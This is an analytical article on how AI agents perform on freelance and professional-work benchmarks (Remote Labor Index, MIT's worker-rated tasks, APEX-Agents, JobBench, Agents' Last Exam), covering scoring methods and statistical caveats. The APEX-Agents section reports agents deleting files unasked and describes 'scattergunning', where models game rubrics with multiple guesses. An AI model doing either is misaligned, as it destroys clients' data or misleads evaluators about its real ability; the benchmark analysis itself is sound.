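The team sorted the reasons evaluators wrote in about 400 early evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A deliverable could have more than one of these faults. One video lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had requested. In some architecture projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. Many agents could not check their work by looking at it or listening to it, so they submitted errors that a person would have noticed at once.

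The early successes included sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, a pair of Halloween advertisements, and interactive charts that needed only code. They tended to be cheap. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). A single project can change this percentage a lot, because one $22,500 project accounts for almost 16% of the total value.

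### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists the rates as percentages, from which it is easy to work out the number of successes.

| Results | Model | Successes out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% |
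| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

Both the paper and the leaderboard describe the scores as coming from the 230 private projects, but these rates fit a total of 240 projects. For example, 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that rate. The scores therefore seem to include the ten public projects as well.

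Fable 5's score also appears as 16.1%, for instance in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both figures fit 35 successes (35/218 and 35/240). The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, so the team apparently graded the remaining 22 projects afterwards and passed three of them.

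The leaderboard gives no margin of error for these rates. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the standard error of a rate *p* would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/240). For Fable 5 that is √(0.158 × 0.842/240), or about 2.4 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 20%. This formula is unreliable for very small counts like Manus's, but a method suited to them gives a range of about 1% to 5%. The rise since launch is much too large to be chance, and Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 probably is too. Opus 4.8's lead of five over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck, and so could most of the order among the older models.

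On METR's tasks and GDPval, models do worse as tasks take people longer. CAIS looked for the same pattern in RLI, but success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took freelancers longer, so CAIS does not report time horizons. Models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they take only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

### Better models or better set-ups

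Some of the improvement since October 2025 comes from the scaffolds. Brand and Burnham suspect that the first results understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour per project, and much of the relevant software was not installed. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 could not be installed because they don't run on the Linux desktops the agents used. Another scaffold strongly encouraged models to use particular image, speech and video generators, so a language model could fail because Google's video generator had garbled the lettering. GPT-5 completed four projects with a scaffold that let it work through a command line, and two with one that made it operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard.

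Agents could spend up to $30 per project, but they spent $2.34 on average and always stopped before reaching the limit, so the budget did not constrain them.

CAIS and Scale AI then added software and allowed much more time. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with these changes. That was nine successes, compared with six for the best model at launch. The one-hour limit and missing programs therefore can't explain most of the early failures.

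For the July results, CAIS changed the set-up again. Agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip when they needed one. They worked inside Claude Code or Codex, their developers' own coding tools, with added controls for graphical programs. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. CAIS found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

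GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are newer models than Opus 4.6 and also ran in this better set-up, so nobody can say how much of their gain over Opus 4.6 came from the model and how much from the set-up. Running Opus 4.6 in the July set-up would help separate the two, but CAIS's update doesn't include that test. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both worked in Claude Code with the same time limit and software. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but CAIS raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per unit of text, and it chose both limits so that most projects would finish within them. Most of the difference in projects passed is therefore probably due to the model.

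### Useful work that still fails

The score of 2.5% was good evidence that a client in 2025 could not send an agent a brief like these and expect finished work. It was of little use for estimating how much AI could help the freelancer, because RLI doesn't record how much of the rejected work was usable. If an agent traced the flat's floor plan perfectly but made unusable pictures of the bathroom, the project would count as a failure, although the tracing might save a designer an hour or two. Some rejected work would have saved no time, since repairing a malformed 3D model can take longer than starting again.

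Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work show how much partial and full success can differ. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on the rubrics. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. On an all-or-nothing measure like RLI's, all six would have scored close to zero. But a model that earns 65% of the points doesn't necessarily save 65% of the labour, because the missing third may be the hardest part, or a mistake that someone has to find before fixing it.

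Agents fail most RLI projects, but OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is already shifting as AI use grows. It also found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings, but the findings fit Brand and Burnham's expectation that, as scores rise, AI systems will become more useful assistants before they replace whole jobs.

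## MIT's study of 6,000 job tasks rated by workers

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each cover only a few dozen kinds of work. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aims to cover nearly every occupation in the United States. To do so, it uses much smaller tasks and simpler grading. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate more than 60,000 answers from 41 AI models to short written tasks. The tasks are based on 6,648 entries in the O\*NET catalogue.

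Mertens and colleagues published a first version in spring 2026 and revised it in July, mainly by adding data. The new results use 60,845 ratings. The spring version seems to have used 17,205, since two tables in the July version still add up to that number. The conclusions are the same, but some older figures remain alongside the new ones. For example, the new introduction forecasts success rates of 88–97% by 2030, while a later passage gives 80–95% by 2029.

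### Waves and tides

The title contrasts two ways AI could become capable of doing people's work. In a crashing wave, models nearly always succeed on tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fail on longer ones. Each new model raises that limit, so people whose tasks are just beyond it see AI go quickly from useless to competent. In a rising tide, success rates are only a little lower on long tasks than on short ones, and each new model does somewhat better on all of them. The success–duration slope is therefore steep in a wave and shallow in a tide. Mertens told MIT Sloan that his group sees a rising tide that affects everyone, rather than a wave that suddenly hits a few people.

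There is a theoretical reason to expect waves. If every step of a task has to go right and an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. How closely real work fits this pattern depends on whether one mistake spoils the rest. An error early in a long calculation ruins the answer, but one weak slide leaves the rest of a presentation usable. Mertens and colleagues describe this in a formal model, where the slope is steeper if the number of interdependent steps grows faster with task length. Their estimates don't depend on the formal model being right.

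### From O\*NET to 12,078 short tasks

O\*NET lists 18,786 tasks. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a text-only language model could cut the time a worker spends on each one by more than 10%, and 11,768 (62.6%) passed. GPT-5 then wrote six concrete examples ("instances") of each task in about 150 words or less. It also checked that each instance represented a meaningful part of the O\*NET task, needed only a text answer and contained all the necessary information. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that had too few valid instances. So far they have ratings for 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

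The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025 and range from Llama 2 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All of them got the same prompt, with a limit of 700 words per answer. Five models answered each instance.

Mertens and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Raters had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative, estimated how long a person would need for it, and rated the five answers. The researchers did not tell raters that AI had written the answers. They discarded about 35% of the data for reasons such as failed attention checks, implausible times and contradictory responses.

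Workers rate each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. Answers rated 1 to 3 need substantial or complete rework, and those rated 4 to 6 are useful after editing. An answer rated 7 meets the minimum requirements and can be used without edits. One rated 8 is also as good as an average worker's, and one rated 9 is better. The main measure of success is a rating of at least 7.

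In one five-minute task, a waiter whose till has stopped working has to write out three bills for a table of five, with different taxes on food and alcohol. A $12 plate of calamari, half price before 6 p.m., is split between two of the bills, so each should show $3. One model charged $6 on both, which made each bill $3.24 too high with tax, and the rater noted the factual error. Another model got all three bills right.

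Longer tasks usually involve writing a plan. In one, a hotel manager has to draw up a weekend rota within a limit of 760 staff hours. The better of two answers lists everyone's shifts and correctly totals them at 514 hours. The worse answer gives no total, only a statement that the rota is within the limit. That is true, since its shifts come to about 400 hours, but the manager would have to add them up to check. The rater called this answer confusing.

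### A slope of −0.27

Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve to the ratings:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β* log₁₀ *T*)))

*P* is the probability that an answer succeeds, *T* is the rater's estimate of the human time in minutes, *α* sets the height of the curve and *β* is the success–duration slope. For ratings of at least 7, *α* is 1.02 and *β* is −0.27. A tenfold increase in task time multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.27), or about 0.76, which lowers a success rate of 60% to about 53%.

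The last two columns of this table follow from the fitted curves.

| Quality level | Success rate, all tasks | Slope | At 15 minutes | At 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better (7+) | 60.0% | −0.27 | 67% | 57% |
| Average worker or better (8+) | 49.7% | −0.26 | 57% | 47% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27.0% | −0.21 | 32% | 25% |

These averages include old and small models, so they understate what the best models could do even in 2025.

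The slope stays shallow in every check. It is −0.24 with controls for raters' characteristics, such as age, education and income. Until February 2026 the survey showed the five answers in a fixed order, which could have biased the ratings. The slope is −0.36 in those ratings and a flatter −0.24 in the later ones, which used a random order.

A time horizon means little on a curve this flat, because a small change in success rate moves it a lot. A passage that seems to date from the spring version gives the leading models of mid-2024 a 50% horizon of three hours. The July equation for leading models gives them roughly 30 hours, although it raises their success rate on three-hour tasks only from 50% to about 58%. The horizon is just as sensitive to the pass mark. With the same apparently older data, requiring a score of 8 instead of 7 reduces it from three hours to nine minutes.

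### Differences between occupations

Average success ranges from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study tests only the written part of each job, so the repair score doesn't measure how well AI mends machines.

The slopes also vary by job family. In about half of O\*NET's families, success falls reliably as tasks get longer, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. In the rest, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Some of those families may have flat curves, but others may just have too few ratings. The paper's table of job families still uses the smaller sample, in which legal work had 250 ratings. Its estimated slope was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.32, so the true slope could easily have been −0.5.

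In that table, personal care and service has by far the steepest curve, with a slope of −0.93, and the paper still mentions this family as an exception. But the steepest reliable slope in the newer summary is only −0.39, so much of the difference was probably due to chance.

### Larger models and newer models

Mertens and colleagues also compared models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with smaller ones. The larger models have a steeper slope, −0.32 compared with −0.23. According to the fitted curves, they lead by about 10 percentage points on five-minute tasks but only 6 on 24-hour tasks.

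Models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by a similar amount at every task length, about 8 points on five-minute tasks and 9 on 24-hour tasks. The slopes for the two groups are almost identical, at −0.27 and −0.28. This is the main evidence for a rising tide over time, since the whole curve moved up without changing shape. Both patterns remain when the analysis accounts for model size and age together.

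The comparison by size is less certain than the comparison by age, because release dates are public but AI companies often don't publish how large their models are. The researchers had to assign many models to a size group, and put OpenAI's o4-mini with the large models and GPT-5 mini with the small ones.

### From 60% to 70%, and on to 2030

The success rate on 1.5-hour tasks, averaged across each quarter's group of leading models, rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The group for the last quarter includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but also cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini.

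To measure the trend, Mertens and colleagues added the release date to the equation:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀ *T* + 0.411 *R*

*R* is the number of years between January 2023 and the model's release. Each additional year multiplies the odds of success by e^0.411, or about 1.5. In the range where most tasks now lie, this raises the success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The average failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

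The forecast for 2030 extends this line. In mid-2024 the odds of success on a 1.5-hour task were about 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.5 every year until January 2030 gives odds of about 15 to 1, a success rate of 94%. Across tasks of different lengths, Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates of 88–97% at the minimally sufficient level, 85–96% at the level of an average worker and 78–91% above that level.

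The calculation assumes that the odds keep growing at the same rate and the slope stays the same. The slope did not change measurably over the period studied, and another common type of curve gave similar forecasts. But the data cover little more than two years of model releases, and Mertens and colleagues warn that other curves could give very different dates for success rates near 100%. They regard the forecast as an upper bound, because larger training runs may become too expensive, better algorithms may become harder to find and chips may reach physical limits.

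The forecast may not be an upper bound. The newest models in the data are from August 2025, and other measures have risen faster since then. On GDPval, OpenAI's win-or-tie rate rose from 39% for GPT-5 to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in about eight months. The odds of a win or tie rose ninefold, while the MIT trend implies a rise of about a third over the same period. GDPval uses different tasks and graders, so the MIT success rates need not have risen as fast. On the other hand, raters probably reject some good work. If they reject one good answer in ten, no model can score much above 90%.

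### Why METR's curve is steeper

METR's tasks give a much steeper curve, with a slope of −1.08 when Mertens and colleagues re-estimated it from METR's data. With that slope, a model that succeeds on 67% of 15-minute tasks would succeed on only 28% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 57% on the MIT curve.

METR's results for single models look steeper still. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about −2.3 on the MIT scale. The slope of −1.08 may be less steep because it combines models of very different ability, or because it is calculated using natural logarithms of time, as in METR's formula. Either way, the gap between the two studies is at least as large as the difference between −0.27 and −1.08.

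METR's suite includes tasks that take people a few seconds, and nearly all models succeed on them. The MIT survey has almost nothing that easy. Such tasks could make METR's curve steeper by raising its left-hand end, but when Mertens and colleagues left out the shortest ones, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

**Errors in the reported times.** METR timed people on many of its tasks, while the MIT raters only estimated how long a task would take. Random errors in those estimates flatten a curve, because some short tasks are rated as long and some long ones as short. Mertens and colleagues tested this by starting from a true slope of −1.08 and adding random errors of increasing size. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical (median) error was a factor of 5.5. At that point, half of the raters would be off by at least as much as someone who estimates 11 hours, or 22 minutes,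 for a two-hour task. Mertens and colleagues consider errors this large implausible, which is a good argument against random error as the whole explanation.

The simulation doesn't account for errors that all go in one direction on long tasks. In one instance, the model must design a nine-month leadership programme for a factory with 1,200 employees, which is listed as a week's work. In a real company, much of that week would go on meetings, collecting figures and drafting documents. The model gets the figures in the prompt and writes at most 700 words. If the raters estimated the time for the real job, the longest tasks in the survey are much easier than their times suggest, and the curve would look flat even if models were bad at week-long work. The blog post *Rising Tides*, drafted with help from AI models, also questions the one-week estimate for this task. It suggests that raters may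 also have graded long tasks more leniently, from tiredness or charity. Lenient grading would flatten the curve as well, and the simulation and attention checks might not reveal it.

Pooling 41 models into a single curve can make it flatter than the curves of the individual models. Suppose one model succeeds on everything up to ten minutes and another on everything up to ten hours. Each curve drops sharply, but their average falls in two smaller steps. METR (2026) avoids this by fitting a separate slope for every model. Mertens and colleagues say their curves for individual models are not systematically steeper than the pooled curve, although they don't report that analysis in detail. They do report a slope of −0.25 when each model has its own average success rate, almost the same as without that adjustment. Mixing occupations doesn't explain the flat curve either, because the slope is even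 shallower, at −0.17, when the analysis compares tasks only within the same occupation.

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is the more promising explanation. METR's tasks are mostly research and software problems with a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug. Most of the MIT tasks are open-ended and have many acceptable answers.

How the work is done and checked is a more likely cause of the difference from METR's results than the subject of the tasks. Computing and mathematics is the job family closest to METR's tasks, but its slope in the smaller sample was −0.25, about the same as for the survey as a whole. An agent on a METR task has to get a program running, and a single bug can make it fail the test. A model in the MIT survey only has to write a page or two about a computing problem, and a reader may miss a mistake or accept the answer despite it. The clearest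 test would be to give the same tasks to both kinds of grader, which nobody has done yet.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the spring version of the study, presents it as a challenge to METR's evidence that models can improve in rapid surges. "Overturns" is too strong, because the study has no data on long software projects, where METR found its steep curve. The study is good evidence that the curve doesn't apply to short written answers in most occupations. METR does not appear to have published a reply.

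### What a rating of 7 is worth

The biggest limitation is that no people attempted the tasks, so the study has no human baseline, only each rater's own idea of an average worker. A success rate of 60% would be impressive if experienced workers scored 65% with the same raters and 700-word limit, and much less so if they scored 95%. The finding that 27% of answers are better than an average worker's has the same weakness. Raters may remember their colleagues' work as better or worse than it was, and may be comparing a polished page with something a colleague wrote in a hurry. GDPval's graders, by contrast, had a professional's actual work in front of them.

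Each answer also has only one rater, so the study can't measure how often two people would agree. Even GDPval's more experienced graders often disagreed. Averaging 60,000 ratings reduces the effect of individual errors, but it wouldn't correct a shared tendency to be generous. The raters may have guessed that they were judging AI. *Rising Tides* points out that Prolific advertises itself to AI developers, so its regular users have probably seen such surveys before. It is hard to say whether that would make them stricter or more lenient.

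The choice of tasks favours the models. The study excluded the 37% of O\*NET tasks that, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could not speed up by more than 10%. If models failed all of those, the success rate over the whole catalogue would be about 38% instead of 60%, counting every task equally. GPT-4 was also instructed to consider technology likely to be on sale within 12 to 24 months, so the study may include a few tasks that only later models were expected to speed up. That should lower the success rate slightly. GPT-5 wrote the task instances and was one of the models tested, which may have given it a small advantage.

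The format removes much of what makes long jobs difficult. Models never had to open a file, use a program, ask a client what they meant or keep track of a project over several days. They also could not fail because of missing or broken files, as agents often do on the Remote Labor Index. On the survey's four-hour task, which is to prepare a presentation of 10 to 12 slides for a customer's executives, a model passes by writing out the content as text, whereas GDPval would require the actual slides.

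The sample is also incomplete. Mertens and colleagues plan to cover more than 900 occupations. The ones covered so far pay slightly less than the full set (a median of $29, compared with $33) and include too much white-collar work. The researchers think occupations with fewer available raters may also be harder to automate, in which case success rates will fall as the survey grows.

### From tasks to jobs

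The study measures how well models answer written tasks and has no data on employment. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) presented the spring version as reassurance about jobs, reporting that AI would change how people work but not replace them en masse, which the study doesn't show. Mertens and colleagues write that a quickly rising tide of improvement across many tasks could still have large effects on the labour market. They see some reason for optimism because such steady improvement is easier to see coming than a sudden jump in a few tasks.

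The researchers also give reasons why a company could not simply hand over 60% of these tasks to AI today. The survey's prompts include all the necessary information, but collecting it in a real office may be expensive, slow or restricted by law. Setting up an AI system also costs money, which a small firm may not earn back if it rarely does the task. When AI does take over part of a job, the effect on the worker depends on which tasks it takes. Losing routine paperwork may make a worker more valuable for the skilled work that remains, but losing the skilled part may leave them competing with many more people for lower pay.

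Checking the AI's work also reduces the savings, as it does on GDPval. *Rising Tides* gives the example of a legal brief that counts as minimally sufficient but saves little time if somebody has to verify all of it.

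## Professional tasks graded by rubrics and programs

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the MIT study all rely on people to grade the work, which is slow and expensive. Three suites from 2026 also use realistic professional tasks, but software grades them. APEX-Agents and JobBench use an AI judge with a rubric, while Agents' Last Exam relies mostly on programs. Automated grading makes it cheap to test each new model, but none of the three has a published success rate for people.

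### Who wrote the tasks and what the model receives

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create data for AI developers, produced the benchmark. Teams of experts acted out client projects for five to ten days, with one expert playing the client. They sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides. The 33 projects produced an average of 166 files each, and the experts then wrote 480 tasks that depend on those files. The 256 experts who took part had an average of 12.9 years of experience. The model gets the project's files, mail, calendar and office software, but no web search. Most tasks (422) require only a written reply. In one of the shortest, the model must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from a share price in one file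 and earnings per share in another.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers said which of their duties they would like AI to take over. It covers 35 occupations, chosen because workers were fairly keen to delegate and total wages were high. Experts recruited through Prolific and Upwork sketched the tasks. AI tools helped expand the sketches into instructions, files and rubrics, which the experts then reviewed. The 130 tasks are split evenly between a main set and an easier set. For each task, the model gets a folder of about four files on average, some of which contradict each other, and has an hour to work.

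For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 specialists for finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields and released about a tenth of them. The model gets up to five hours and a virtual computer with the profession's own software. A reference result is in a folder the model can't open.

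### How one JobBench task earns or loses points

In one JobBench task, the model acts as a senior data-entry clerk before an audit. A company has recorded 30 sales orders in both a sales system and a back-office system, and ten of the orders also have scanned handwritten forms. The model must find every disagreement between the records, fill in an error log, produce a corrected master dataset, write a report and complete a compliance checklist. The rubric has 12 checks worth 92 points in total.

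One order is for 75 units at $89.99, which comes to $6,749.25, but the back-office system has $6,794.25. The check for this error is worth 10 points and has four criteria. The error log must give both totals, classify the mistake as a calculation error in the back-office system, record the corrected value, and show the multiplication and the $45 difference. A model that finds and corrects the error but leaves out the multiplication gets none of the 10 points. The score for the whole task is

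*s* = Σ *w*ᵣ*z*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ

where *w*ᵣ is the number of points for check *r*, and *z*ᵣ is 1 if the work meets every criterion in the check and 0 otherwise. A model that fails only this check scores 82/92, or 89%. Li and colleagues chose this strict rule so that a correct figure reached by faulty reasoning would earn nothing.

A strict rule also magnifies any flaw in the rubric. In another order, the handwritten form has a unit price of $5.50, but the back-office system has $5.05. Two digits are swapped, as in two other orders, where 1,200 became 1,020 and $180 became $108. The rubric requires the label "Transposition" for those two errors but "Typo" for the $5.05 price. A careful clerk could reasonably label all three as transpositions and would lose 10 points.

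### What a rubric can miss

None of the 12 checks examines the corrected master dataset, one of the main things the client asked for. The instructions also tell the model to flag orders from unregistered customers. Two orders name "Unknown Supplier Co" and "Mystery Trading LLC", but a model that overlooks both loses no points. A model that counts them among the faulty records could lose 10 points, because the rubric's list of 17 faulty records leaves them out. A missing letter in "Household" is worth 6 points, though an auditor would probably care more about the two unregistered customers.

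Judgement is harder to turn into criteria than facts are. In JobBench's task for reporters, an editor wants a pitch for a front-page story about lead in Connecticut's drinking water and children's health. The state's report did not find water to be the lead hazard in any home investigated, which could undermine the story. The eight checks reward correct tables, a well-sourced log, the right law and the number of lead pipes in each city. No check covers how the pitch deals with the state's finding, or whether an editor could publish a story based on the pitch.

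Rubrics also miss errors that nobody foresaw. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, although they were never asked to. Their criteria cover only what a complete answer needs, so a run could delete a client's file and still pass.

A model can also exploit a rubric by offering many possible answers, one of which might match. Mercor (2026) calls this "scattergunning" and penalises it in version 1.1 of APEX-Agents. A client who received five valuations of the same company would still have to work out which one was right, so such an answer would be of little use.

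### When a program does the grading

Sun and colleagues reject any task that could only be graded by asking an AI whether the result looks right. Code grades 93.2% of the task types they have released. AI judges grade the other 6.8%, which mostly involve images and video, by answering narrow questions, such as whether a game's map has the same layout as the original.

Many of the programs first apply a pass-or-fail test and then give partial credit. In one manufacturing task, the model plans the path of a cutting tool. If a simulation shows a collision, the score is zero. Otherwise the program compares the simulated part with the reference:

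score = 0.70*a* + 0.30*b*

Here *a* is the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference, and *b* is the share within 2 mm. A part with 60% of its surface within 0.3 mm and 90% within 2 mm scores 0.69. It still counts as a failure, because the pass rate counts only tasks with full credit as passes.

Such a program gives the same result every time, and fluent writing doesn't affect it. But it needs a definite target, which limits the kinds of work a suite can include. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because there is nothing objective to check. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the maps, characters and events. The suite therefore tests whether a model can build something to a specification, and is a much weaker test of whether it can decide what to build. A program also checks only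 what its author thought to check, which is one reason code can pass its tests and still be unusable.

### How often AI judges agree with experts

Vidgen and colleagues found that their APEX-Agents judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 individual verdicts. Marking every criterion as failed would have produced 71.6% agreement. GDPval's automated grader reached only 66% agreement, but its task is harder because it has to predict which of two documents a professional would prefer, while the APEX-Agents judge usually has to decide only whether an answer contains a particular fact. High agreement does not show that the experts chose the right criteria.

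Small errors add up when an answer must meet every criterion. The judge wrongly failed 4 of the 212 criteria that experts had passed (1.9%). If such errors were independent, it would reject about 7% of perfect answers with four criteria (1 − 0.981⁴). The true rate may be lower, since the judge passed all 480 of the experts' reference answers, but those answers are probably easier to grade and closer to the rubric's wording than a model's answers are.

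The evidence for JobBench's judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, is weaker because Li and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.5 instead of with people. The two judges' overall scores for each tested model were within 0.7 points of each other, but judges can reach the same average while disagreeing about individual checks, and they can make the same mistakes. Grading a full run cost about $2 with Grok and about $40 with Opus. Sun and colleagues report no agreement figure for the few tasks in Agents' Last Exam that use an AI judge.

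### Scores in autumn 2026

Gemini 3 Flash had the best APEX-Agents score in January 2026, completing 24.0% of tasks. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%.

Some of that rise may come from changes to the test. Mercor once ranked Gemini 3.5 Flash first, with 49.6%, but its *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* announced a new leader with only 43.5%. The tasks, the grading or the settings must have changed in between. Settings matter because models can do better when they reason for longer. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, warns that its APEX-Agents scores are not comparable with the public leaderboard, partly because the leaderboard uses maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark separately and gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 47.1%,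 close to Mercor's 49.6%.

These rates are averages over repeated attempts, but an employer would also want to know how consistent a model is. In January, GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% on all eight. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra completed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, the highest rate of any model.

On JobBench's main set, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 45.9% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 42.7%. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier set. Both models came out in April 2026, so newer models may do considerably better.

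GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate on Agents' Last Exam in the June 2026 paper, at 24.0%. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, with 45.9%. But the set of public tasks had shrunk from 152 to 122. Two other sources give some of the same models' results on earlier sets: Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard with 147 tasks, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the team behind the benchmark.

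| Model | 152 tasks | 147 tasks | 122 tasks (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | – | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 45.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5.2 points higher on version 1.1 than on the original set and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.4 points higher, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on both. The new version therefore seems easier for some models, and no single correction would make old and new scores comparable. Most of the improvement since June is probably real, because Opus 5.5 was already 14 points above GPT-5.5 on the 147-task set.

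The order at the top is less certain. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 56 of the 122 tasks, Opus 5.5 completed 53 and GPT-6 Astra 52. If the tasks were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error for each score would be about nine percentage points.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks in several scaffolds. One scaffold, ALE-Claw, is their own, and the others are existing products or projects.

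| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 24.0% | – |
| ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenClaw | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| Cursor | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Claude Code | – | 13.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Cursor, but GPT-5.5 led by six points in OpenClaw. Opus 4.7 got its lowest score in Claude Code, its own developer's scaffold. But on JobBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 36.9% of the points in Claude Code and 30.6% in OpenClaw, so no scaffold is best for every kind of work.

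Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold. Pass rates in OpenClaw differed by up to 16.8 points between models, compared with 4.9 points between scaffolds for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Opus 4.7. But the range between models includes some weak ones, so the scaffold could easily matter as much as the model to someone choosing between the two or three best. The scaffold can also have little effect. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, for example, passed 29.5% of tasks on version 1.1 in both Codex and Claude Code.

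### What a professional would have scored

The top scores on JobBench and Agents' Last Exam are both 45.9%, but one is a share of points and the other is the share of tasks with full credit. Neither shows how close the model is to a professional, who would not necessarily score 100%. APEX-Agents has about four criteria per task on average. If a professional met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, they would pass 0.95⁴, or 81%, of four-criterion tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon's 82.4% would be about the human level. If they met each one 99% of the time, they would pass 96%, and the model would be well behind.

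Vidgen and colleagues had experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch, without having seen them before. The experts took an average of 1.37 hours, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours, and the exercise revealed minor problems in 10% of the tasks. But the paper doesn't report how many of the experts' answers passed, so it provides no human baseline. The reference answers can't serve as one either, because experts checked them against the rubric while writing them.

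The lack of a human baseline is more of a problem because of how the suites chose their tasks. Experts writing APEX-Agents tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them, which tends to leave tasks that those models fail. By contrast, Li and colleagues kept a JobBench task only if AI agents had collectively passed more than 90% of its rubric over several runs. With human scores on the same tasks, readers could tell how much of a model's failure comes from task selection and how much from a lack of professional skill.

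GPT-5.4 scores 83.0% on GDPval but 38.9% on JobBench, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that GDPval is close to saturation. The two scores are on different scales, because GDPval compares the model's work with a professional's, while JobBench grades it against a rubric. If professionals earned about 35% of the points on JobBench, the two results would be consistent. That seems unlikely, but nobody has published professionals' JobBench scores, so it can't be ruled out.

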